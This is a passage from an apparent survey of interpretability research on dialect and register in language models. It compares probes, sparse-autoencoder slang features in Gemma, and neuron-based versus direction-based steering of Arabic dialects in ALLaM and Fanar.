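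Similarity also does not predict how well a model performs. At the last layer, dialect versions were more similar to the standard text than 10 of the 11 other kinds of rewriting were. Yet AAE lowered accuracy on ReDial by 3.1 points, while the other kinds lowered it by 0.04 to 1.2 points. Making AAE hidden states more similar to standard ones might therefore not improve comprehension.

### Twenty-six varieties of Arabic

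Arabic is a test case with many closely related varieties. Models often understand a question in dialect but answer in Modern Standard Arabic (MSA), the formal written variety, possibly because they convert dialect to MSA internally. *Does Modern Standard Arabic (MSA) Dominate Arabic Dialects in LLMs?* (Sallouh, Popovič and Färber, 2026) looks for signs of this conversion in five models, using travel sentences translated into MSA and the dialects of 25 cities. It uses 400 sentences per variety for BLOOM and mGPT, and 100 for Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and ArabianGPT.

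The probe used the hidden state of a single token to predict one of 26 varieties. Its accuracy ranged from 0.19 to 0.25 across the layers of BLOOM and from 0.14 to 0.21 in mGPT, and was lowest in the middle layers. Random guessing would have an accuracy of 0.038, so the hidden states contain information about dialect.

The researchers split the data by token, which may have inflated these scores. Words from the same sentence could end up in both the training and test sets, and common words surely did. Each dialect also had few writers, so the scores may partly reflect differences between individual writers rather than dialects.

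To measure how separate the varieties are, Sallouh and colleagues adapted a method from *Language Dominance in Multilingual Large Language Models* (Shani and Basirat, 2025). The method reduces the hidden states at each layer to the dimensions along which they vary most, then represents each variety as a Gaussian distribution with a centre and a spread. These distributions are used to calculate the probability p(v | x) that a token x belongs to variety v.

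Assigning every token to its most probable cloud produces a clustering, which the researchers compare with the true labels using normalised mutual information (NMI). In a common form,

NMI = 2 × I(V; C) / (H(V) + H(C))

where V is the true variety, C is the assigned cloud, I is the information they share and H is the uncertainty in each. NMI is 0 if the assignments reveal nothing about the varieties and 1 if they match them perfectly.

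Average NMI was about 0.1 in mGPT and 0.2 in BLOOM, well below the values for distinct languages such as English and Hindi. The varieties overlapped heavily, but tokens still tended to fall in their own variety's cloud. The most frequent confusions were between neighbouring cities, such as Rabat and Fes.

Dialect separability stayed fairly stable across Llama's layers. In Qwen, it fell sharply in the early layers and then partly recovered. In ArabianGPT, which was trained mostly on Arabic data, it stayed high until the later layers and then collapsed. The best layer for reading dialect in one model may therefore not be the best in another.

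### Does MSA dominate inside the model?

Overlap alone does not show that MSA dominates, because dialects also share words, script and grammar with each other. Sallouh and colleagues therefore looked for a pull in one direction. For a token x from dialect d and a competing variety c, they computed the likelihood ratio

Λ(x, c) = p(d | x) / p(c | x)

A ratio below 1 means the token fits the competitor better than its own dialect. The ratio was below 1 in about 30% of all comparisons, with little change from layer to layer. For distinct languages, this share rose sharply in the middle layers.

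Sallouh and colleagues also computed a dominance score for each variety, which is the average probability that probes assign to it on tokens from all the other varieties. MSA's score did not stand out. All scores stayed close to 1/26, or 0.038, the value for an even spread, even after removing function words or the first 20% to 60% of each sentence. They conclude that MSA is one variety among many inside these models, and that the models' tendency to write MSA must arise elsewhere. They suggest three possible causes: the amount of MSA in the training data, its more consistent spelling, or later training on human preferences.

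The result is weaker than it looks, because complete conversion to MSA would also produce an even spread. If a model turned every dialect entirely into MSA in its middle layers, the hidden states for all 26 varieties would overlap completely, and every variety would score 1/26. The probe's above-chance accuracy rules out this extreme case, but it does not rule out a model that converts most of each sentence and keeps a trace of the dialect.

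The likelihood ratio in Shani and Basirat's method has a related limitation. Because each cloud is the one that best fits its own variety's tokens, those tokens cannot, on average, have a higher log-likelihood under the MSA cloud. A more direct test would be to check whether a Cairo sentence lies closer to its MSA version than to its Tunis or Muscat version, and whether the same is true of every other dialect.

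Compression may also distort the results. Holmström and colleagues applied Shani and Basirat's method to 21 models and found that it had kept only two dimensions wherever it indicated strong mixing of languages. A probe could not tell the languages apart in those two dimensions, but it was 96% to 99% accurate in the discarded ones. The sharp rise for distinct languages, which Sallouh and colleagues cite as evidence that their test can detect dominance, may therefore be partly an artefact. In the dialect experiment, Sallouh and colleagues reduced the problem by keeping at least 200 dimensions for BLOOM and mGPT, and they found no stable dominance with other minimums from 0 to 300. But NMI generally rose as they kept more dimensions, so the low values partly reflect the compression.

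Other methods might also give a different answer on the same hidden states. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut, 2026) compared clouds of this kind with methods that convert intermediate hidden states directly into words. In Llama 3.1, the words still tended towards English at layers where the clouds were already closer to the language of the task. Similarly, the hidden state of a dialect sentence could lie among those of other dialect sentences and still be converted into MSA words.

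Sallouh and colleagues are right that a model's habit of writing MSA is not evidence that it converts dialect to MSA internally, but their test doesn't settle whether it does. Overlap between dialect and MSA representations may matter even if MSA doesn't dominate. They cite an earlier experiment in which separating the two during fine-tuning improved the model's dialect text.

### Why the English and Arabic scores differ

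The two sets of probe scores look contradictory, but the tasks were very different.

| | Yang | Sallouh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Varieties to choose from | 2 | 26 |
| Accuracy from guessing | 50% | 3.8% |
| What the probe reads | One hidden state after a whole prompt | The hidden state of one token |
| How close the varieties are | AAE and standard English | Includes neighbouring cities |
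| Probe accuracy | 99% to 100% | 14% to 25% |

The likelihood ratios roughly show how much the number of choices matters. If a token fits a competing variety better in 30% of comparisons, it fits its own at least as well in the other 70%. The Arabic hidden states therefore look much more informative against a single alternative than the 25% accuracy suggests. The 70% may be somewhat too high because the same tokens both define and test the clouds.

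Weak evidence from single tokens also adds up over a text. With two varieties to choose between, if each token independently favoured the right one 70% of the time, a majority vote over 25 tokens would be right 98% of the time. Real tokens are not independent, so the gain would be smaller, but ReDial prompts are often longer than 25 tokens.

Text classifiers show how much a whole sentence helps. Salameh, Bouamor and Habash, in *Fine-Grained Arabic Dialect Identification*, identified the correct variety out of the same 26 for 67.9% of sentences, using the text alone rather than a language model's hidden states. The sentences averaged seven words. The city often can't be identified from a single token, because neighbouring dialects share most of their common words. Even many whole sentences are acceptable in several dialects, so no probe could score 100% on such data.

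A fair comparison would use the same unit of text and the same number of choices in both languages. A probe that read whole sentences and only had to distinguish MSA from the dialect of one distant city would probably score far above 25%. A probe that read single tokens of AAE would score well below 99%, because a word such as "the" is the same in both varieties and only the words before it can indicate the dialect.

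## Finding sparse features for informal register

Training a probe requires labelled examples of a property the researcher already has in mind. A sparse autoencoder learns features without labels, and researchers work out afterwards what each feature responds to. The fullest study of a language variety using this method, by Kialy and colleagues, is about slang rather than dialect.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

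Each number in a hidden state usually helps represent several properties. A sparse autoencoder is designed to separate these properties using an encoder and a decoder.

The encoder computes an activation for every feature. For a hidden state h, the activation of feature i is

a_i = σ(e_i · h + c_i)

Apart from σ, this is the score of a linear probe with weights e_i and constant c_i. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) treats a sparse autoencoder as a set of probes without known labels.

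The function σ sets most activations to zero. In the JumpReLU version, each feature has a learned threshold below which its activation becomes zero. A top-k autoencoder keeps only the k largest activations. *LangFIR* (2026) explains that older versions zero only the negative values and rely on a training penalty to keep the rest small. In the autoencoders that *Language Defaults Before Content* uses, hundreds of features out of tens or hundreds of thousands remain active. A feature "fires" on a token if its activation there is above zero.

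The decoder multiplies each activation by that feature's direction, d_i, and adds up the results:

ĥ = a_1 d_1 + a_2 d_2 + … + b

If only features 7 and 12 fire, with activations of 3 and 5, the reconstruction ĥ is 3d_7 + 5d_12 + b, where b is a constant vector. Each d_i has as many numbers as the hidden state, so researchers can add it to hidden states to steer the model. The encoder weights e_i determine when feature i fires. They can differ from d_i because, to detect a property well, they may also have to cancel out other properties that overlap with it.

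Training adjusts all these numbers to minimise

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ × (number of features that fire)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises using many features, so a larger λ gives sparser but less accurate reconstructions. Neither term rewards features that people can interpret.

### Features that fire on slang

Kialy and colleagues studied Gemma-2-9B-IT, a chat model from Google with 42 layers. They used ready-made sparse autoencoders for layers 9 and 20, each with 131,072 features, about 37 for every number in the hidden state. Their sentences use 130 English, 18 Hebrew and 15 Russian words that have both a literal and a slang sense, with 3,282 slang uses and 5,329 literal ones. They recorded which features fired on the tokens of the word itself and gave each feature a score:

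Δ_i = P(feature i fires | slang use) − P(feature i fires | literal use)

Suppose a feature fires on 30% of slang tokens and 5% of literal ones, giving it a score of 0.25. The three languages together have 5,256 slang tokens and 7,697 literal ones, so the feature fires on about 1,577 slang tokens and 385 literal ones. Its precision, the share of its firings that are on slang, is 1,577 / 1,962, or about 0.80. Its recall, the share of slang tokens it catches, is 0.30. Labelling every token as slang would give a precision of 0.41. Precision also depends on how common slang is. If only 1% of tokens were slang, the same feature's precision would be about 0.06.

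The two highest-scoring features that all three languages share at layer 20 look like this:

| | 35440, slang (%) | 35440, literal (%) | 93521, slang (%) | 93521, literal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 59.9 | 7.8 | 40.7 | 1.0 |
| Hebrew | 24.0 | 2.8 | 13.4 | 0.3 |
| Russian | 28.8 | 1.3 | 43.0 | 1.0 |

Across all three languages, feature 93521 has a precision of 0.966 but a recall of only 0.240. Feature 35440 has a precision of 0.849. Other features catch more than 85% of slang tokens but also fire on many literal ones. So Gemma has no single slang feature that is both accurate and complete. The pooled figures depend heavily on a few Hebrew words, because Hebrew supplies roughly three fifths of the slang tokens and five words account for 78.5% of its slang examples.

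Kialy and colleagues then ranked the features separately for each language and compared the three top-100 lists. Nine features appeared in all three lists at layer 9, and ten at layer 20. At each layer, the lists together contained 250 different features, and more than 200 of them appeared in only one list, so most of what distinguishes slang in this model is specific to one language.

An overlap of nine or ten is still far more than chance would produce. Kialy and colleagues shuffled the slang and literal labels within each language 10,000 times and rebuilt the lists each time, which gave an average overlap of 0.74 and a maximum of 7. Random lists would have an expected overlap below 0.0001, but that baseline is too low because features that fire often are more likely to get into the lists.

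The shared features also point in somewhat similar directions. At layer 20, the average cosine similarity between two of them is 0.152, which is 7.8 times the typical size of their similarity to random features (0.0195). At layer 9 the ratio is 4.3. A cosine of 0.152 corresponds to an angle of about 81 degrees, so two shared features are still close to perpendicular, though Kialy and colleagues call the subspace "geometrically coherent". Other groups of features with related meanings might cluster just as much, so comparing the shared features with some of those would be more informative than comparing them with random features.

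### Steering with the shared features

To test whether the shared features affect what Gemma writes, Kialy and colleagues averaged their ten directions at layer 20, scaled the average to length 1 and called it v. They added αv to the hidden state at every token the model generated. A positive α should make the text less formal and a negative one more formal. They used six values of α from −150 to 100 on 20 sentence openings, such as "The coffee from that shop tastes", in nine languages. GPT-4o-mini rated the formality of each completion from 0 to 1.

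| Language | Used to find the features? | Correlation of α with formality | Correlation of judge with a human rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | Yes | −0.506 | 0.768 |
| Hebrew | Yes | −0.398 | 0.474 |
| Russian | Yes | −0.505 | 0.368 |
| German | No | −0.458 | 0.803 |
| Japanese | No | −0.508 | Not tested |
| Thai | No | −0.499 | Not tested |
| Amharic | No | −0.437 | Not tested |
| Hindi | No | −0.425 | Not tested |
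| Georgian | No | −0.328 | Not tested |

The steering worked about as well in the six new languages as in the original three. Average formality in the new languages fell from 0.548 at α = −150 to 0.245 at α = 100, with most of the change in the informal direction. The correlations between α and formality are moderate. A correlation of −0.5 means α accounts for about a quarter of the variation in formality scores.

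Random features had almost no effect. With α at −150, 0 and 150, the shared features gave a correlation of −0.791 in English and −0.743 in German, while five random sets of ten averaged 0.006 and −0.060. This is also evidence against the judge mistaking garbled text for casual text, because pushing just as hard in random directions barely changed formality scores.

About 90% of completions stayed in the target language. Hebrew, Russian and Japanese exceeded 95%, and every other language was above 80%. Most of the switches were to English, and they were more common when α was positive. This matters for the claim of transfer because a completion that switched from Georgian to English slang would get a low formality score without showing any control over Georgian register. Recomputing the correlations without the completions that switched language would show how much they contribute.

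The features that all three languages share may not be the best for steering. In another test, Kialy and colleagues steered each source language with features from the top 20 of the other two, leaving out any in its own top 20. At layer 20 the correlations were between −0.72 and −0.77, much stronger than with the shared core. Steering also worked better at layer 9 than at layer 20 (−0.62 to −0.64), although the shared features cluster less at layer 9.

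### Register, praise or word sense?

Kialy and colleagues use the same words in both senses so that a feature cannot score highly just by detecting a word. This works only if every word has about the same share of slang uses. Suppose one word appears 90 times as slang and 10 times literally, and another appears 10 times as slang and 90 times literally. A feature that fires on every use of the first word and never on the second scores 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, even though it responds to the word and not to its register. Computing the score separately for each word and averaging would fix this.

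Comparing three languages reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because some of the words are translations of each other. All three lists include a word for "fire", and "bomb" is among the five most frequent slang words in both Hebrew and Russian. A feature for the concept of fire could activate in all three languages. Shared meanings might also help explain why Hebrew shares more features with Russian alone than with English alone (14 versus 5 at layer 20). Kialy and colleagues tentatively attribute this difference to Hebrew and Russian both having less training data. Shuffling the labels can't reveal this confound, just as it can't for a probe.

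The two senses also differ in more than formality, since "fire" in "That movie was straight fire" is figurative and expresses praise. Kialy and colleagues found that the words most promoted by the directions of the two top features included "awesome" and "coolest" as well as "dudes" and "homie". Their example of informal steering on a sentence about a film also produced praise in all three source languages, such as "so good" in English.

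Approval can't be the whole explanation. Frequent slang words in the data include a Hebrew word for "messed up" and the Russian for "trash", along with English "man" and "check", which don't express approval. Steering "Yo, that party was" towards formality gave "a lot of fun. I met some interesting people", which is less casual but still positive. And a feature for fires or bombs probably wouldn't make Thai sentences about coffee less formal. The steering vector must therefore contain something related to register, but it averages ten features and could work even if only some of them are about register. About half of the shared features promote recognisably informal words, while the others have no obvious pattern.

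Better test sentences could separate the explanations. A register feature should fire on casual complaints as well as casual praise, but not on formal praise such as "a superb performance". A feature for figurative meaning should also fire on a formal metaphor, such as "her speech lit a fire under the committee". Rating the steered completions for sentiment as well as formality would also help. Kialy and colleagues doubt that register can be separated cleanly from meaning, because speakers express register partly by choosing what to say and how to feel about it. They fairly describe the features as strongly associated with informal register.

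Some of the slang and literal labels came with the source texts, and GPT-4o-mini supplied the rest. When checked by hand, its slang labels had a precision of 0.96 on 50 English sentences and 0.92 on 100 Hebrew ones, so random labelling errors are probably not a serious problem. A systematic bias would be harder to detect, because GPT-4o-mini also judged the formality of the outputs. All the results come from one model, so the shared core may be particular to Gemma.

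### What sparse autoencoders can miss

A model may represent a property even if no feature for it turns up. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested four types of autoencoder on artificial hidden states built from 3,200 known directions. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real text, all four types explained 71% of the variance. Yet three of them, including JumpReLU, recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, almost all of them common ones. The top-k version recovered 43%.

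Dialect features may be hard to find with sparse autoencoders. Habitual "be" is rare in most training text, so a sparse autoencoder can reconstruct hidden states well on average without a feature for it. Training on a corpus with plenty of African American English might help. A property can also be spread over many features. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026), a study of simulated mortgage decisions, steering showed that information about race mattered, but sparse autoencoders with about 16,000 features did not isolate it.

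Features that look meaningful can also be less informative than they seem. Korznikov and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on real hidden states but kept each feature's direction close to a random starting point. These autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 on a test of causal editing, while fully trained ones scored 0.90 and 0.72. A list of slang words next to a feature is therefore weak evidence that the autoencoder has found one of the model's own units of computation, though the feature could still be a useful direction for steering.

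Counting how often a feature fires also ignores how strongly it fires, which can matter for accents. In *Towards Interpretable Framework for Neural Audio Codecs via Sparse Autoencoders*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to distinguish American from British accents using sparse features from audio codecs, which are networks that compress speech. For DAC, a codec that mainly represents acoustic properties, the strengths of the activations alone were more informative than which features fired. For SpeechTokenizer, which represents more of the phonetics, the reverse was true. If dialect in a text model resembles the DAC case, a score like Δ would miss much of the relevant information.

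### Comparison with simpler methods

Researchers who can already name a property need a reason to prefer sparse autoencoders to a prompt or a difference of averages. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared these methods on 500 concepts in two Gemma models. In the detection test, each method had to identify texts that contain a concept. The score was AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a random text with the concept above a random text without it, so guessing would score 0.5. In the steering test, a language model gave each output three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is zero if any rating is zero.

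| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights | – | 0.615 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen by its published label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen using labelled texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |

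Difference of means, the same calculation used to find the dialect direction, beat sparse autoencoders at both detecting concepts and steering the model. Using labelled texts to choose the autoencoder features made them much better at detection but slightly worse at steering. Apparently, the feature that best detects a concept is not always the one that produces it.

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, explain this by distinguishing input features, which respond to patterns in the text, from output features, which change what the model writes. Few features do both strongly. To find output features, they amplify a feature once on the neutral opening "In my experience," and check whether the words associated with its direction become more likely. Keeping only features that did well on this test raised the steering score at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B from 0.293 to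 0.546. That is close to the 0.602 that Wu and colleagues reported for LoRA, but about half the 1.075 for prompting. Part of the apparent gain comes from dropping concepts that have no good feature, which leaves an easier set.

Later results are mixed. On the smaller Gemma model, *From Input to Output* (2026) used a language model's descriptions of what activates each feature and how the feature affects the output. Measured over different shares of the concepts kept, its selection beat the output test by 30.5% and no selection by 23.2%, which implies that the output test did slightly worse than no selection. Jørgensen and Hansen labelled features using tags from Stack Exchange posts. The best-matched features steered almost as well as LoRA, but prompting did better. Because their method picks the labels that best fit the existing features, it shows that some features steer well but doesn't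 show that a good one exists for any given concept.

Kialy and colleagues chose features by how often they fired. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) finds that picking the features with the highest statistical scores is not the best way to steer, so other features might control register better than the ones Kialy and colleagues chose. They compared their vector only with random features, and subtracting average hidden states or asking Gemma to write casually might work better.

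Sparse autoencoders may be more useful when researchers don't know what they are looking for. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that the negative results for sparse autoencoders come from tasks that specify the concept in advance, while the successes come from discovering concepts. To check a dialect direction, researchers could run both sides of their matched texts through a sparse autoencoder and list the features that differ most. If many of those features were for swearing, missing capitals or tweets, that would reveal confounds that researchers couldn't see from the direction alone.

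### From slang to dialect

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have used sparse autoencoders to look for AAE, or any other dialect, in a text model. The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) describes work on language identity, tense and writing systems. It warns that features that seem to respond to a language may instead respond to its script. Kialy and colleagues largely avoid this confound because English, Hebrew and Russian use three different scripts.

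Other studies concern style. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports features in deeper layers for formal and conversational English, and *From Profiles to Steering Vectors* (2026) uses sparse features to imitate a user's personal writing style. Researchers have also studied features related to race, as in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?* (2025), and to stereotypes, as in *Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs* (2026), but this work does not look for language varieties. The closest work on dialect in text models is *Can Dialects Be Steered Like Languages?* (Elozeiri, Abassy and colleagues, 2026), which uses neurons and directions in Arabic models rather than sparse features.

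The results on slang may not carry over to AAE. Slang is mostly vocabulary, so its features can fire on a single word, whereas much of AAE is grammar. *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) found single features that controlled some literary techniques, but none that controlled free indirect discourse, in which a narrator gives a character's thoughts without a tag such as "she thought". The paper suggests that such techniques depend on structure rather than words and may not have a feature of their own. The same could be true of negative concord, which links several words in a sentence.

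A search for AAE features could start with habitual "be". A feature for this construction should fire on "working" in "He be working", but not in "He working" or "He will be working". By that word, the model has enough context to recognise the construction. If the feature also fired on misspelled standard English, it would more likely be responding to unexpected text than to the dialect. Researchers could then check whether ablating it changes how the model interprets the sentence, how it describes the speaker, or both.

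## Comparing individual neurons with distributed directions

Adding a direction to a hidden state changes nearly every number in it. If dialect depended on a small set of neurons, researchers could adjust those without changing the rest of the model. Elozeiri and colleagues tried both approaches in two Arabic chat models, ALLaM (7 billion parameters, 32 layers) and Fanar (9 billion, 42 layers). Adding a direction steered the models' output better than adjusting neurons in most tests, but some of that advantage may come from how the researchers adjusted the neurons.

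### Selecting neurons by entropy

The selection method comes from *Language-Specific Neurons* (Tang, Luo and colleagues, 2024), which used it for whole languages. Researchers run text in each variety through the model and record how often each feed-forward neuron fires, meaning that its activation is above zero. A neuron with firing rates p_1, …, p_n for n varieties gets the score

H = −(q_1 ln q_1 + … + q_n ln q_n), where q_k = p_k / (p_1 + … + p_n)

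H is the entropy of the neuron's firing across varieties, measured in nats, and is lower for more selective neurons. Suppose a neuron fires on 60% of tokens in Cairo Arabic, 5% in Rabat Arabic and 5% in Modern Standard Arabic (MSA). Its shares q are 0.857, 0.071 and 0.071, so its entropy is about 0.51. A neuron that fires equally often on all three has the maximum entropy, ln 3, or about 1.10.

Entropy doesn't depend on how often a neuron fires overall. Rates of 0.6%, 0.05% and 0.05% would also give 0.51, even though that neuron rarely fires. Elozeiri and colleagues therefore kept only neurons that were in the lowest 1% for entropy and also in the top 5% for firing rate in at least one variety. They compared MSA with the dialects of six cities, using translated everyday sentences from the MADAR corpus. They found 677 to 2,026 neurons per dialect in ALLaM and 1,970 to 3,604 in Fanar, at most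 0.6% of the feed-forward neurons.

The score underrates neurons that respond to dialect in general. A neuron that fires equally often on all six dialects and never on MSA separates dialect from MSA perfectly, but its entropy is ln 6, or 1.79, close to the maximum of 1.95 for seven varieties. It therefore ranks far behind a neuron that fires only on Cairo Arabic.

### Earlier work on formality and politeness

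Tang and colleagues found neurons that affect a model's performance in a whole language. When they switched off the Chinese neurons in LLaMA-2 70B, GPT-4's rating of the model's Chinese answers fell from 4.30 to 2.46 out of 10. Switching off random neurons left it at 4.18.

Style proved harder to isolate than language. Lai, Hangya and Fraser (2024), in *Style-Specific Neurons for Steering LLMs in Text Style Transfer*, applied the entropy method to pairs of styles in LLaMA-3 8B and found that the selected neurons overlapped much more than they did between languages. For the writing of Democrats and Republicans, nearly 95% of the selected neurons were the same. The researchers therefore took the most active neurons for each style and discarded any that both styles shared.

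They then asked the model to rewrite sentences in the opposite style with some of these neurons switched off. Switching off the neurons for the original style raised the success rate by 0.5 to 4.6 percentage points. But the text became less fluent whichever style's neurons they switched off. The table gives the text's perplexity under GPT-2, and lower perplexity means more fluent text.

| Rewriting | No neurons off | Original style off | Target style off |
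|---|---|---|---|
| Informal to formal | 92.5 | 104.2 | 113.1 |
| Formal to informal | 87.7 | 96.8 | 106.2 |
| Impolite to polite | 105.4 | 127.3 | 136.1 |
| Polite to impolite | 92.3 | 105.1 | 112.5 |

The style neurons probably also help with ordinary word prediction, so removing them damages more than style. Switching off the same number of random neurons would show how much of the damage is specific to these. Lai and colleagues restored fluency by changing how the model chose its next word, which worked around the problem without finding neurons more specific to style.

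### Where the dialect neurons are

Most of the Arabic dialect neurons are near the output. In ALLaM, layers 29 to 31 contain 69.5% of them, counting a neuron once for each variety it belongs to. In Fanar, layers 37 to 41 contain 50.6%, and a smaller group is in the middle layers. Tang and colleagues found language neurons at both ends of LLaMA-2 70B, with about 7,000 in the second layer alone. Arabic varieties share a script and much of their vocabulary, so there may be fewer differences for the early layers to encode. But language neurons can also be concentrated in late layers. *CLaS-Bench* (2026), a comparison of steering methods across 32 languages, found most of those in Llama 3.1 8B in layers 24 to 28 of 32.

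The dialects share many of their neurons with each other and few with Modern Standard Arabic (MSA). Elozeiri and colleagues measured this overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in at least one.

| | ALLaM | Fanar |
|---|---|---|
| Between two dialects | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Between a dialect and MSA | 0.09 | 0.14 |

For two sets of equal size, an index of 0.40 means that 57% of each set is shared, while 0.09 means about 17%. Neighbours such as Aleppo and Beirut, or Doha and Riyadh, overlap most. A neuron selected for Cairo is therefore often shared by several spoken dialects, and boosting it may not push the model towards Egyptian Arabic in particular.

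### Extracting and adding the direction

The dialect direction at a given layer is a difference of means:

v = (1/N) × Σ (h(dialect sentence i) − h(MSA sentence i))

Here N is the number of sentence pairs and h is the average hidden state over a sentence's tokens. Elozeiri and colleagues put each sentence in the model's turn of a chat, because they would later steer the model there. The sentences came from the corpus, so v reflects how the model processes existing dialect text in that position rather than text the model generated.

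As the model generates an answer, the researchers replace each hidden state h at that layer with h + αv. They don't rescale v, so α = 1 shifts the hidden state by the average gap between MSA and the dialect. In the main tests, they steered one layer between 19 and 23, with α between 1 and 3, for only the first 30 tokens. ALLaM usually continued in the dialect after 10 to 20 steered tokens, while Fanar needed longer steering.

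The direction for Cairo hardly changed when they used 4,000 pairs instead of 12,000, so sampling noise is not a serious problem.

In Fanar, the direction worked best at layers 19 to 24, well before most of the selected neurons. The middle layers may already represent which dialect to use, and the late neurons may help turn that into words. If so, the two methods locate different stages of the same process.

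### Which steers better?

For the main comparison, the prompts were in the target dialect and a good answer would be in the same dialect. To steer with neurons, Elozeiri and colleagues multiplied the activations of the selected neurons by 2 in ALLaM and by 4 in Fanar. They scored the answers in three ways. The automatic score, ADI2, uses a dialect classifier:

ADI2 = P(text is dialectal) × P(text is in the target dialect)

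Gemini 2.5 Flash also rated each answer from 1 to 5 for fluency, coherence and dialect authenticity. Two Arabic-speaking annotators per dialect used the same scales, and together they covered 7,200 answers. The table gives ADI2 and the average of the three ratings. Each cell lists the results for no steering, neuron steering and direction steering.

| Model and dialect | ADI2 | Gemini | People |
|---|---|---|---|
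| ALLaM, Egyptian | 0.31 / 0.47 / 0.51 | 4.14 / 3.98 / 4.71 | 3.70 / 4.11 / 4.23 |
| ALLaM, Moroccan | 0.17 / 0.31 / 0.31 | 3.36 / 3.77 / 4.39 | 3.30 / 3.62 / 3.63 |
| ALLaM, Saudi | 0.04 / 0.03 / 0.12 | 3.58 / 3.28 / 4.15 | 3.54 / 3.44 / 4.07 |
| ALLaM, Syrian | 0.09 / 0.06 / 0.16 | 3.87 / 3.49 / 4.47 | 3.69 / 3.72 / 4.14 |
| Fanar, Egyptian | 0.02 / 0.12 / 0.38 | 3.18 / 3.03 / 4.45 | 3.51 / 3.34 / 3.86 |
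| Fanar, Moroccan | 0.03 / 0.07 / 0.41 | 2.94 / 2.58 / 4.06 | 3.01 / 2.86 / 2.66 |
| Fanar, Saudi | 0.00 / 0.00 / 0.01 | 3.46 / 3.24 / 3.54 | 3.33 / 3.26 / 3.29 |
| Fanar, Syrian | 0.01 / 0.01 / 0.04 | 3.17 / 2.97 / 3.65 | 3.53 / 3.22 / 3.62 |

Neuron steering raised ADI2 for Egyptian and Moroccan in both models but barely changed it for Saudi or Syrian. Gemini judged the neuron-steered answers better than unsteered ones only for Moroccan in ALLaM. People preferred ALLaM's neuron-steered answers over unsteered ones for Moroccan, Egyptian and, narrowly, Syrian. For Moroccan, they rated neuron steering and direction steering almost equally.

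The direction outperformed neurons on every measure in most rows of the results table, although human evaluators saw no benefit over unsteered Fanar for Moroccan or Saudi. The Saudi results may be weak partly because the evaluation paired that dialect with training material from Doha as well as Riyadh. Elozeiri and colleagues also tuned both methods on Egyptian and Moroccan, which may explain some of the larger gains for those dialects.

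Also reducing the activity of the MSA neurons did not consistently improve results. This fits Sallouh and colleagues' finding that MSA does not appear to dominate dialect representations inside models.

A harder test steered the answers to 300 MSA prompts towards a dialect. Neuron steering failed completely, with an ADI2 of zero and the lowest possible authenticity rating from Gemini. The direction raised ALLaM's authenticity rating to 4.11 for Egyptian and 4.00 for Moroccan, and to between 2.33 and 3.30 for four other dialects. In Fanar, the rating reached only 2.23 for Egyptian and 2.19 for Moroccan, and stayed at 1.12 for Saudi, barely above the minimum. So the direction can induce a dialect absent from the prompt, but reliably only in ALLaM. Fanar's overall rating for Saudi was still 3.61 because fluent, coherent MSA scores high on the other two scales.

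When the prompts were in dialect, a simpler method, instructing ALLaM to answer in the target dialect, gave a higher ADI2 than the direction did for all four dialects. The results for the direction are therefore more useful as evidence about what the hidden states contain than as an argument for steering this way.

### When the model judge misses bad text

For Moroccan answers from Fanar, Gemini and the annotators disagreed about whether steering with the direction had improved the text.

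| Fanar, Moroccan | Fluency | Coherence | Authenticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, no steering | 3.86 | 3.70 | 1.46 |
| People, direction | 2.18 | 2.53 | 3.26 |
| Gemini, no steering | 3.87 | 3.89 | 1.07 |
| Gemini, direction | 4.21 | 4.07 | 3.90 |

The annotators and Gemini both found the steered text much more Moroccan. But the annotators found it much less fluent and coherent, while Gemini rated it slightly higher on both. This was the most extreme case, but steering with the direction lowered the annotators' fluency ratings in seven of the eight combinations of model and dialect, usually by less than 0.6 points.

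Across all the answers, Gemini's authenticity ratings agreed well with human ratings, with a weighted kappa of 0.78 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). For fluency, the kappa was only 0.14. Judging fluency is somewhat subjective, but two human annotators still reached 0.51 with each other. Showing that steering preserves fluency therefore requires human ratings, at least for Arabic dialects.

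Steering can also change the meaning. When asked to rephrase a Syrian line that means "even if the whole world were against me, I wouldn't give you up", ALLaM kept "me" without steering but wrote about everyone being against *you* when steered with the direction. One example can't show how common such errors are. The coherence rating takes into account whether an answer responds to its prompt, but the study has no separate measure of how well the model understood it.

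### Why did the neurons do worse?

Elozeiri and colleagues explain the gap by how little of the dialect direction the neurons can produce. Each feed-forward neuron adds a fixed vector to the hidden state, multiplied by its activation. The weighted sums of the selected neurons' vectors in layer l form a subspace S_l. Coverage is the share of the direction's squared length that lies in these subspaces, added up over the layers:

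coverage = Σ ‖projection of v_l onto S_l‖² / Σ ‖v_l‖²

Here v_l is the dialect direction at layer l, and its projection is the closest vector the neurons could produce. Coverage ranged from 5% to 21%. In a single layer, 21% would mean even the best combination of neurons points about 63 degrees away from v_l.

Some coverage is inevitable, because a few hundred vectors span a noticeable part of a space with a few thousand dimensions. As a baseline, Elozeiri and colleagues drew 1,000 random sets from the unselected neurons, each with as many neurons per layer as the selected set.

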